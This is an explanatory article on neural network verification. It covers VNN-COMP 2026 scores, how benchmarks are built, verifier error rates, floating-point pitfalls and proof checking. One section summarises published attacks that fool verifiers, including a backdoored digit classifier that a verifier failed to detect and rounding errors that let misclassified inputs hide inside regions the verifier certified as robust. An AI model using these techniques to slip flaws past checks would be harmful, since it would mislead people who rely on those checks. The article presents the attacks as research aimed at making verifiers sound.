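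Bright, a new verifier from Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva at the University of Kent, finished seventh with 1,000.5 points. It handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so it entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 11 alone, it would have come third, ahead of PyRAT with 995.4 points and NeuralSAT with 948.0. This comparison favours Bright because its developers chose the benchmarks, but the 13 missing scores don't measure how well it verifies the networks it was made for.

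NNV solved fewer instances than Bright (1,991 to 2,048) but finished two places higher because it scored points on more benchmarks. That breadth is valuable to a user with a wide variety of networks, but a user who only has convolutional ReLU networks would do better to look at the individual benchmarks than at the overall ranking.

Agate, a tool by the unaffiliated developer David Shriver, proved 254 properties but finished with a score of 0. A last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, and the resulting penalties cancelled its points on every benchmark. Shriver has since fixed the bug.

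The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking in the same way. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the neural network category of ARCH-COMP had to compromise on the problems, and that some tools may have benefited more than others.

### Can scores measure progress?

A tool's score on a benchmark is a percentage of the best tool's points, so it doesn't show whether the best tool has improved from one year to the next. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on Challenging Certified Training by solving 38 of 60 instances. It would also have scored 100 by solving only ten if every other tool had solved fewer. Its total of 2,344 means it was the best tool on nearly every benchmark.

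The problems rarely stay the same between competitions, which makes counts of solved instances less informative. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, used four networks in 2022 but only two of them in 2024. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

ACAS Xu is the closest thing to a fixed reference for comparing results across years. In 2017 Reluplex spent more than four days on the first property and still left four networks undecided. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, which include that property on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Faster hardware explains only part of this change from hours to seconds. The benchmark has little left to measure, since even CORA missed only two instances and NeuralSAT three.

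Rankings are no better than scores as a measure of progress, because they depend on who else takes part. nnenum fell from sixth in 2025 to eleventh in 2026 because five of the six newcomers finished ahead of it, but it was still sixth among the seven tools that competed in both years. Those seven finished in the same order as before, except that PyRAT overtook NeuralSAT and NNV overtook CORA.

NeuralSAT's fall from second to fourth may not reflect a change in the tool, because the 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code. If the 2026 entry is correct and not left over from 2025, the fall came from different benchmarks, stricter checking and changes in the competing tools.

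### Does any other tool add to the winner?

A user who chose the tool that solved the most instances on each regular benchmark would solve 3,242 instances in total, compared with 3,164 using α,β-CROWN alone. Of the 78 additional instances, 77 are ACT's disputed results on ViT and one is a TinyImageNet image.

Two tools with the same total on a benchmark may have solved different instances. At the level of whole benchmarks, though, the other tools add little to what α,β-CROWN solves. A second verifier is more useful for checking the first one's results, or for speed. On the first ACAS Xu query, nnenum took 1.0 seconds, PyRAT 2.1 and α,β-CROWN 2.4, while NNV took 98.

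### Method or engineering?

According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. But a GPU alone doesn't determine a tool's ranking, since PyRAT came third in 2025 on the machine without one and third again in 2026 on a machine with one.

α,β-CROWN's method clearly contributes to its results. SuperSimple computes its bounds with the α,β-CROWN team's library but has no branching, and it proved only about a quarter as many properties as α,β-CROWN. Rivals have also adopted the team's ideas. Bright implements α-CROWN and β-CROWN, Vibecheck tunes its slopes as α-CROWN does, and NeuralSAT also uses the team's library.

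The methods are public, however, so they no longer fully explain α,β-CROWN's lead. Bright uses the same basic algorithms but proved 89 properties on CIFAR-100, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Bright's developers do not mention cutting planes, but this may not explain the difference, because Vibecheck's developers do not list them as a separate technique either and Vibecheck proved 125. On TinyImageNet, Bright proved 104 properties and the other two tools proved 139 each. The remaining difference probably lies in the implementation: how many cases the tool can process per second, which ReLU it splits first, and how well the developers have set the parameters for each benchmark. In 2026, α,β-CROWN had nine people working on it and had been in development for six years. Bright had two people, and its developers say that it is still under construction.

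## Which properties do the benchmarks test, and who chose them?

The 2026 ranking compares tools on 30 benchmarks, 11 of which test whether a classifier or object detector keeps its answer when its input changes slightly. These 11 contain 62% of all instances. The table categorizes all 30 benchmarks, mostly based on their proposers' descriptions, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce. The cruise control benchmark and the two variants of ACAS Xu have no description, so their categories are based on their names.

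| Property | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness around a given input | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, *cora*, Challenging Certified Training, ViT, YOLO, Traffic Signs, VGGNet16, MetaRoom, Dist Shift, SafeNLP | 2,227 |
| Control and stability | ACAS Xu, cersyve, LSNC-ReLU, Adaptive Cruise Control | 328 |
| Prediction error, or limits on a prediction | NN4Sys, cGAN, LinearizeNN, ml4acopf | 344 |
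| Monotonicity, or comparison of two networks | Monotonic ACAS Xu, Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 100 |
| Synthetic tests | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLLVerifyBench | 192 |
| Several kinds | Collins RUL CNN, ReluSplitter | 182 |
| No description | MalBeWare, CCTSDB-YOLO, Collins Aerospace, Smart Turn | 245 |

SafeNLP, the set of sentence classifiers, supplies almost half of the robustness instances. Without it, robustness falls to 45% of all instances. The ranking gives each benchmark the same weight, so the number of benchmarks affects it more than the number of instances. All 11 robustness benchmarks are in the regular track, where they account for 46% of the possible points.

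The control benchmarks cover larger input sets. LSNC-ReLU concerns a Lyapunov function for a network that flies a small drone, and each query covers a ring-shaped region of the drone's possible states. In cersyve, one network marks states of a system as safe. The verifier must prove, for all states within fixed limits, that every marked state is safe and that the system can never leave the marked set.

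Versions of 25 of the benchmarks were already in the 2025 contest, according to the list by Kaulen and colleagues. Of the five new ones, only Challenging Certified Training, which tests local robustness, reached the regular track. The other four exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0 and went to the extended track, so the teams may have voted against the format rather than the properties.

### The proposers

Ladner and colleagues name the proposers of 22 benchmarks. Teams that competed in 2026 proposed 13 of them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, Stony Brook three, and the teams behind CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple one each. Several of the remaining nine also come from inside the community. For example, the Marabou team proposed Dist Shift, and Edoardo Manino, who helps organise the competition, proposed SAT ReLU. Collins Aerospace is the only company on the list.

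The results suggest that the α,β-CROWN team did not pick benchmarks to suit its own tool. The tool scored the full 100 points on all 17 regular-track benchmarks that its team did not propose. It lost points only on ViT, TinyImageNet and SoundnessBench, three of the seven that its team proposed. Vibecheck scored slightly more than α,β-CROWN on those seven together (646 points to 644).

The teams ranked below the top two have more reason to complain. PyRAT averaged 84 points on the other 17 benchmarks but 54 on these seven. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately makes its benchmarks hard, which probably widens the gap between the top two tools and the rest.

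VNN-COMP asks anyone who writes a paper about a benchmark to explain its relevance and discuss its assumptions and limitations. But a paper is optional, and seven benchmarks, including all six in the extended track, had no description when the 2026 report came out.

### How a benchmark is made

Someone proposing a robustness benchmark starts with a trained network and some test images, then chooses ε. Simple bounds prove every property if ε is too small, and nearly every property is false if it is too large. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara used three traffic-sign networks, three images for each and five values of ε from 1 to 15, apparently on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Most of the 45 properties were false, and no tool proved any of the rest. Smaller values of ε would have made the benchmark a better test of proof methods.

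Many proposers also discard instances. For ViT, the α,β-CROWN team fixed ε at 1/255, a single brightness level. It removed every image that an attack could break or that CROWN-style bounds could easily prove robust, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. α,β-CROWN's result of 61.5% is therefore the share it proved of the images that two quicker methods had failed to settle, not the share of all images on which the networks are robust. For CIFAR-100, the team kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to catch unsound verifiers.

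The time limits follow from the six-hour budget. A benchmark with 200 instances can allow about 100 seconds for each, while SafeNLP, with 1,080 instances, allows 20. The CORA team chose a shorter total to reward fast verification. Some benchmarks exceed the budget. In Ladner and colleagues' statistics, the limits add up to 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf.

These choices affect which answers a tool needs to find. No tool found a counterexample in ViT, NN4Sys, YOLO or VGGNet16, so "unsat" may be the right answer to all 484 of their instances. In three extended benchmarks, Monotonic ACAS Xu, Collins Aerospace and Smart Turn, all 106 instances have counterexamples, so a tool could get full marks with a good attack alone. The perfect scores of α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck on Smart Turn, whose network takes several kinds of input, therefore don't show that either tool can prove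 properties of such a network.

Proposers also simplify the application until verifiers can handle it. The NN4Sys benchmark includes a learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of networks in which one network's output selects the next network to run. Verifiers had poor support for this selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead. For the YOLO benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network. A proof about either replacement doesn't apply to the original system.

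The competition leaves out some properties. *NN4SysBench*, which presents the wider collection behind NN4Sys, includes a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over a congested link, with a property that spans several steps. The competition version does not include this network. Properties of a controlled system over time are mostly tested at ARCH-COMP, which had 12 such benchmarks in 2026, according to Sasaki and colleagues.

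### ReluSplitter

As verifiers improve, old benchmarks become too easy. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes old instances harder to verify by rewriting their networks without changing the functions they compute. It does this by destabilising stable neurons, which are ReLUs that stay on, or stay off, for every allowed input and so need no approximation.

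One way to destabilise a neuron is to write a straight line as the difference of two ReLUs. Let s = x1 + x2, which lies in [−2, 2], and take the neuron h = max(0, s + 5). It is always on, so h = s + 5, and h − s is always 5. Now replace the neuron with

h = 5 + max(0, s) − max(0, −s)

This gives the same value for every s, but both of the new ReLUs can be on or off. With DeepPoly's lines, max(0, s) is at most 0.5s + 1 and max(0, −s) is at least 0, so the verifier gets

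h − s ≤ 6 − 0.5s ≤ 7

Tuning the slope of the lower line, as α-CROWN does, reduces the bound to 6. Splitting on the sign of s gives the exact value of 5, but the verifier must then check two cases instead of one.

The 2026 benchmark applies ReluSplitter to instances from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and triples the time limit for the rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances. PyRAT, which had solved every ordinary ACAS Xu instance, solved 94, and SuperSimple, which has no branching, solved 52. The benchmark therefore distinguishes between the weaker tools but not between the two best. ReluSplitter also adds no variety to the properties, because every rewritten instance keeps its old one.

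### Why parameter counts mislead

Most of the networks are small by current standards. Ladner and colleagues list network sizes for 25 benchmarks, though the entry for YOLO appears to belong to a different benchmark. Of the other 24, 12 have no network with more than a million parameters, and only four have one with more than ten million.

VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest benchmark network. Stanley Bak's properties for it range from allowing a change to one randomly chosen pixel to allowing changes to all of them. When only one input value can vary, the input set is a line segment. Each neuron in the first layer takes its input from a window of 3 by 3 pixels, so the change reaches at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The verifier doesn't need to approximate the others because their values are fixed. The change spreads in later layers, but if it is small, most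 ReLUs there stay on or stay off. Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 properties.

LSNC-ReLU is at the small end of the list, with 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. Its queries cover whole regions of the drone's states, so a larger share of the ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

TLLVerifyBench has networks of up to 67 million parameters, but they take only two inputs. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, built them by stacking separate computations into one fully connected network, which leaves many of the weights at zero. SobolBox, which evaluates the network at sample points without using its internal structure, solved all 32 instances.

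The number of ReLUs that can switch within the input set would be a better guide to difficulty, but the competition report doesn't list it. The number depends on the property and on how tight the verifier's first bounds are.

### The argument over small boxes

Several proposers offer their benchmarks as alternatives to ordinary local robustness. The Marabou team notes that researchers mostly study handcrafted changes to images, although real-world changes matter more in practice. The cersyve proposers object that most benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, cover only part of the state space or a small set around each data sample.

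In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem arises because a specification should cover the inputs the network will receive in use, but for most applications nobody can describe that set mathematically. Researchers therefore define a small region around each known example. Cordeiro and colleagues class local robustness as a "geometric" property because its definition does not refer to what the data mean.

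The regions can be extremely small. MetaRoom tests whether a robot still recognises an object after its camera moves, and its proposers give a movement of 0.01 millimetres as an example. They also simplified the movement to lower and upper limits on each pixel's value. The resulting region includes many images that no camera movement could produce, but leaves out the images that a movement of several centimetres would produce.

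Another weakness is that some of the networks are too inaccurate to use for anything important, even with robustness proofs. The two vision transformers in ViT classify only about 60% of test images correctly, and the two networks for ε = 8/255 in Challenging Certified Training classify less than 58% correctly.

Local robustness is a good property for comparing verifiers. Its definition fits on one line and means the same thing to every team, and anyone with a labelled data set can generate thousands of instances, whereas the ACAS Xu properties came from the engineers who had designed the collision avoidance software.

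The Dist Shift benchmark also supports the argument that small boxes are a useful test before moving to more realistic properties. The Marabou team placed a second network in front of a digit classifier. This network takes a fixed image and a short list of numbers and produces a slanted version of the image. The verifier checks a small region of those numbers, so it can test a realistic change using an ordinary query with limits on each input. Six tools solved all 72 of the benchmark's instances.

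A tool that does well on one kind of property may do poorly on another. NeuralSAT solved 137 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, more than any tool except the top two, but none of the 80 LSNC-ReLU instances.

Even researchers who work on other properties tend to test them on familiar networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) presents SABRE, a method for properties that relate one run of a network to another, and evaluates it on ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs. On the traffic signs, SABRE solved 33 instances, while two methods that split neurons individually solved 23 and 24. Reusing old networks makes it easy to compare methods, but it doesn't show whether any user needs the property.

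### The embedding gap

Engineers state requirements in terms of speeds, distances and switches, but a verifier accepts only constraints on lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Many of them have worked on verifiers or specification languages, including Marabou, PyRAT, NNV and Vehicle.

They describe a program s that relies on a network f. A function e turns real quantities into the network's inputs, for example by rescaling them, and a function u turns the network's outputs back into something the program can use. To show that the program meets its requirement Ψ, one has to prove three statements:

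- f has the property Ξ, which concerns only lists of numbers;
- for any network with property Ξ, the combination of e, the network and u has a property Φ, which concerns real quantities;
- if the combination has property Φ, the whole program satisfies Ψ.

In Daggitt's example of a car in a crosswind, Ψ is the requirement that the car stays on the road, and Φ is the limit on how the controller may respond to the position readings. A verifier proves only the statement about Ξ, which is the same limit as Φ after rescaling.

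Some quantities are harder to translate, such as a switch x encoded as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The exact condition, x = 0 or x = 1, gives the verifier two cases, and each additional switch doubles the number of cases. Users therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. An "unsat" answer to this looser query still holds for the real switches, but a counterexample may set x to 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

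Vehicle, which compiles readable properties into queries, is the only attempt Cordeiro and colleagues know of to bridge this gap with a programming language. The user writes the requirement in real quantities and includes e and u in the specification. Vehicle can also export the property to Agda, where the user can prove the step from Φ to Ψ. It can also produce a training objective, so engineers can train a network for the same property they later verify.

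Vehicle also makes specifications much shorter. A short Vehicle file can cover a whole data set, while VNN-LIB needs a separate long query for each image. However, Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, which has its own specification language but doesn't support e and u.

Vehicle works best where the user can write e as a formula, as with the car's position. No formula defines which pixel values show a pedestrian, so a Vehicle specification for an image classifier still has to describe small boxes around known examples, though more concisely.

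### Aircraft parts and power grids

Collins Aerospace proposed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a pump, from a series of sensor readings. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they are worn instead of on a fixed schedule. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

- robustness: the estimate changes little when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%;
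- monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%;
- "if-then" rules: when the readings lie in given ranges, so does the estimate.

Seven tools solved all 62 instances, so current verifiers can solve problems of this kind and size. The networks violated 17 of the properties.

The power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its networks take electricity demand as input, and its properties limit violations of the rules on power balance, line load, generator output and voltage. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and refuted six. The proposers admit that their changes to the demand don't exactly match physical laws. They also adjusted the permitted violations until a simple attack failed, so a proof doesn't show that the grid stays within limits an operator would accept.

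Companies have also started to use the benchmarks. Since its first 2026 release, MathWorks' software has included a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, which shows engineers how to check all of the competition's ACAS Xu properties. MathWorks helped pay for the competition's computing that year.

Collins Aerospace takes part in the competition partly because aviation authorities have to certify safety-critical functions. The company regards checking a network's correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that the network has no unintended behaviour. In 2023 it wrote a report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on using formal methods for this purpose. But Ladner and colleagues describe no case in which a proof about a network contributed to a certification decision. An authority would also need evidence that the proven properties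 make the aircraft safe, which none of the competition's verifiers can supply.

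## How often are verifiers wrong?

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers penalised 1,135 answers as incorrect. Agate gave 955 of them. The other twelve tools gave the remaining 180, along with about 24,100 definite answers that were not penalised, so roughly one in 135 of their definite answers was wrong by the organisers' count.

Ladner and colleagues count false "unsat" answers in the same column as invalid or missing counterexamples, and they count a false "unsat" only if another tool found a valid counterexample. The figure is therefore not the rate of false proofs, which are the more serious error because a bad counterexample is easy to expose.

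### How a proof can be false

The simplest cause is a bug in the verifier. DeepPoly's upper line for the small network from the first section is h ≤ 0.5z + 1. A programmer who forgets the 1 gets y ≤ x1, which is at most 1, and the verifier then wrongly reports that y ≤ 1.5 is proved, although the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. A bug like this is easy to overlook because the tool looks better when it reports more proofs in less time.

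Rounding inside the verifier can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Verifiers usually compute their bounds in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. If the true upper limit is just above the threshold but the computed one is just below it, the verifier reports a false property as proven. DeepZ prevents this by rounding its bounds outward.

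A verifier with neither fault can still be wrong about the network that runs, because of the mismatch between real and rounded arithmetic that Roy and colleagues describe. Take a network with one input and one ReLU:

y = max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

Suppose x lies between 0.5 and 1, and the property is that y is at least 0.5. With real numbers, the ReLU is active, the two large constants cancel and y = x, so the property holds. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) are 2 apart, so the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and y is 0, which violates the property.

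| Arithmetic | x | x + 16,777,216 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0.75 | 16,777,216.75 | 0.75 |
| 64-bit floating point | 0.75 | 16,777,216.75 | 0.75 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | 16,777,216 | 0 |

The proof is correct, but the 32-bit network violates the property on every allowed input. Rounding outwards helps only if the verifier rounds as coarsely as the network does. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives a range of [0, 2] for y, so the verifier returns "unknown". In 64-bit arithmetic, it gives [0.5, 1], so the verifier wrongly reports that the property holds for the 32-bit network.

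### Attacks on verified networks

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce those weights, but someone who wants to fool a verifier can choose them. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and four colleagues did something similar by building networks whose weights differed so much in size that the verifier's arithmetic lost the small terms. They then hid a backdoor in a digit classifier, so that a pattern in the image made the network give wrong answers, and the verifier did not detect it. Slightly perturbing the weights defeated this attack, but the team suspected that other attacks would be possible.

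Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT attacked ordinary trained networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They adjusted an image's brightness until a complete verifier could only just prove the network robust around it. They then searched the verified region and found inputs that the running network misclassified. They also constructed a network that made an incomplete verifier give a wrong result.

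Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that numerical errors in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs. The two attacks show that this can happen, but not how often, because the attackers chose their cases. A proof that holds by a wide margin should be much harder to break than one that barely holds.

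### Verifying the code itself

One response is to verify the program that computes the network, with its actual arithmetic. This is hard because an ONNX file doesn't specify many details of the computation. Floating-point addition gives different results in different orders, and software libraries have several fast ways to compute a convolution, each of which rounds differently.

Manino and colleagues illustrate the problem with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). With real numbers, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but the larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. 32-bit numbers are further apart just above 16 than just below it, so the denominator, which is just above 16, rounds up by enough to outweigh the increase in the numerator.

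Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The team knew the right answer for each program in advance because it either built the program to have that answer or tried every possible input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number. The team ran eight verifiers for ordinary software on these programs, with the settings the tools' developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024.

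On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some of the programs call mathematical functions such as tanh, whose code is unavailable to the tools, but supplying that code hardly helped.

These figures suggest that users can't yet avoid the rounding problem by switching to software verifiers, though those tools may improve. Most of them did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench, and the benchmark's new version has been part of SV-COMP since 2026. The figures don't measure the error rates of α,β-CROWN or Marabou, which are different kinds of program.

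### The penalties of 2026

Five of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP's regular track (Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright) received no penalties. The table shows the penalties for the other eight, based on the results that Ladner and colleagues list for each benchmark.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | all 17 it entered, with 661 on SafeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | SafeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
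| nnenum | 58 | SafeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

David Shriver blames a late bug for Agate's invalid counterexamples, and most of the penalty counts are consistent with that. Agate took 661 penalties on SafeNLP, where 662 properties are false, and 46 on ACAS Xu, where 47 are false. In these cases, Agate seems to have correctly answered "sat" but supplied a corrupted counterexample.

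The bug may not explain all of Agate's penalties. On cGAN, a benchmark of image generators, Agate received 18 penalties on 21 instances, but α,β-CROWN had proven eight of the 21 properties, so at least five of the penalties were for properties it had proven. The same reasoning gives at least eight such cases on the power-grid benchmark and one on NN4Sys. Unless α,β-CROWN's proofs are wrong, Agate reported counterexamples that do not exist in these cases.

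ACT's results on Dist Shift are more worrying. The benchmark has 64 true properties and eight false ones. ACT proved all the true ones, refuted one of the false ones and took a penalty on each of the other seven. A tool that answered "unsat" to nearly everything would get the same results. If that is what happened, there is even less reason to trust ACT's 200 proofs out of 200 on ViT. But the totals would also be the same if ACT had given seven invalid counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, it left only one false property unrefuted, so at least two of its three penalties there were for invalid or missing counterexamples.

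To guard against false proofs, ACT also runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the bounds it has computed. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but the check misses the bug if no sample produces such a value.

The totals don't show which kind of error NeuralSAT and nnenum made. The organisers have published every tool's individual answers, so an outsider could find out.

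### Why agreement is weak evidence

The organisers gave credit for 13,202 "unsat" answers in the regular track, counting each tool separately. Only the 325 on SAT ReLU concern properties known beforehand to be true. The rest count as correct because no tool produced a valid counterexample.

A tool can receive credit for an "unsat" answer without having proved it. SobolBox, whose method cannot prove anything, received credit for nine such answers on cGAN, one more than α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck or PyRAT.

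Several tools giving the same answer is somewhat better evidence, but the tools are not independent. Several rely on the α,β-CROWN team's library or algorithms, so a bug in the library or a mistake in a shared formula could affect several tools at once. Most of the tools also make the same assumption about real numbers.

### Benchmarks with known answers

SAT ReLU avoids the problem by building networks from logical formulas whose satisfiability is already known. Edoardo Manino, who also led the work on NeuroCodeBench, generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones. Each has 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. He turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer, using an encoding much like the one used to prove NP-completeness.

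The network has two outputs. When every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if the formula is satisfied. The second is positive whenever some input is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so one exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. This is good evidence about how they handle small fully connected ReLU networks. It is no evidence about convolutions or attention, since the networks have neither.

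SoundnessBench tests more of the code. Huan Zhang, Zhouxing Shi and four colleagues developed it, and some of the six also developed α,β-CROWN. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how they choose certain inputs, then train a network to misclassify them while classifying most nearby inputs correctly and robustly. An ordinary attack then finds no counterexample, so the verifier has to go on to its proof method. Since the designers know that a counterexample exists, any "unsat" result is a false proof.

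The original collection has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It includes convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks with S-shaped activation functions. The team used it to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. So three of the best-known verifiers, including the team's own, could give false proofs, and years of competition had not exposed all the bugs.

Kaulen and colleagues report that every SoundnessBench instance in the 2025 competition had a counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, and five tools reported the same 14 properties as true. SuperSimple's attack found none of the deliberately hidden counterexamples, while PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45.

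CORA found none either, but it received no penalties because it answered "unknown" when it had no proof. This is what a sound verifier should do, though it earned CORA only 26 points out of 100. Even with this benchmark, a clean result only rules out bugs that these particular networks can trigger.

### When is a counterexample valid?

Before 2026, the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the constraints by a small tolerance, because verifiers and the reference software round differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem. On the small network, y ≤ 2 is true because the maximum of y within the allowed square is 2, at (1, 0). The input (1.00001, 0) lies just outside the square and gives y = 2.00002. With a tolerance on the inputs, it would count as a counterexample to a true property, and a verifier that correctly proved the property could receive the penalty.

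In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and divided the results into three groups:

- If the input and the output both meet the query's constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and overturns any "unsat" answer.
- If the input meets them exactly and the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but other tools' "unsat" answers stand.
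- Anything else is incorrect.

The compromise lets two contradictory answers both earn points. If the property is y ≤ 2, one tool can prove it while another submits the point (1, 0), where y is exactly 2, as a counterexample. This should matter only for properties that are true or false by a very small margin.

VNN-LIB 1.0 did not specify which arithmetic counts, but the check also settles this, because ONNX Runtime uses floating-point numbers. On the network with the constant 16,777,216, the check would accept x = 0.75 as a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, and a verifier with a correct proof about real numbers would lose 150 points. That is arguably the right result for a user who intends to run the network.

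### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof of an "unsat" answer, which a much simpler program can check. Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at each leaf.

When both ReLUs in the small network are on, y = 2·x1. The input limits include x1 ≤ 1, and multiplying that by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the query y ≥ 2.5. The proof only has to record which constraints to combine and the multiplier 2. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. The checker multiplies and adds, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

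On the ACAS Xu networks, Isac and his colleagues almost always obtained proofs, with little extra running time. On large problems, proof size is a bigger obstacle than running time, because each settled case needs its own list. A search through a million cases produces a million lists to store and check.

In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, NeuralSAT's developers Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer proposed a proof format that other verifiers can also use. Their proof records the tree of on-off choices and leaves more of the arithmetic to the checker, which makes the file smaller but slower to check. They tested the format on 400 verification problems involving 16 networks.

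Other verifiers save time by replacing the network with a smaller one that covers all its behaviour. A proof about the smaller network is not enough by itself, so *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), preliminary work by Yizhak Elboher, Isac, Katz and two colleagues, adds a second proof that the replacement is valid.

The competition's organisers call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. Such proofs would expose bugs in a verifier and errors in its rounding. But a checker that works with real numbers would still accept the proof about the network with the constant 16,777,216, because that proof is correct.

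## Why did formal methods and machine learning researchers approach certified robustness differently?

Some networks withstand strong attacks, but verifiers can prove them robust on very few images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained one such network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to tolerate changes of up to ε = 2/255. It classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, and 73.3% stayed correct under a standard set of attacks. But a complete verifier with up to ten minutes per image proved it robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

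Researchers in formal methods usually take the network as given and try to build a better verifier. De Palma, who works in machine learning, trained a second network that was easier to verify. Its accuracy on unchanged images fell to 81.6%, but its certified accuracy on the same 500 images was 64.4%. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust.

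### Where the two groups publish

Ladner and colleagues reproduce each team's description of its tool, with references to the team's own papers. The table sorts these papers by where they appeared.

| Tool | Formal methods, software engineering or control | Machine learning or other AI | Preprint or manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| CORA | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 5 | 2 |

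Four of NNV's papers and the papers on Reluplex and Marabou appeared at CAV, a formal methods conference. The work on proof production in Marabou appeared at FMCAD, another formal methods conference. The five α,β-CROWN papers in the third column appeared at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine learning conferences. So α,β-CROWN, which won a contest held at a formal methods symposium, comes mostly from the machine learning literature. NeuralSAT's developers publish in both fields, which suggests that researchers can now move between them fairly easily.

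A typical formal methods paper presents a tool that other people can run. The researchers fix the networks and properties, then measure how many queries the tool answers and how quickly. Exact answers and support for new kinds of network or property count as strengths. In papers on certified training, researchers fix the data set and ε but can choose any weights, and they report standard accuracy and certified accuracy.

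The citations follow the same division. De Palma and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) both cite Reluplex for the proof that verification is NP-complete. To prove robustness, De Palma uses OVAL, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos use α,β-CROWN. Both tools come from machine learning groups.

Cordeiro and colleagues depict training and verification as parallel pipelines with few established connections. They warn that the two sides can even define robustness differently. Their definition limits how much the network's outputs may change. Certified accuracy allows any change that leaves the correct class with the highest score, so a network can satisfy either condition and fail the other.

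### Training against a bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high score. Robust training aims to reduce the largest loss anywhere in the box of allowed changes around each image. Computing this worst-case loss exactly is as hard as verification, but two quicker calculations enclose it:

L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_ver

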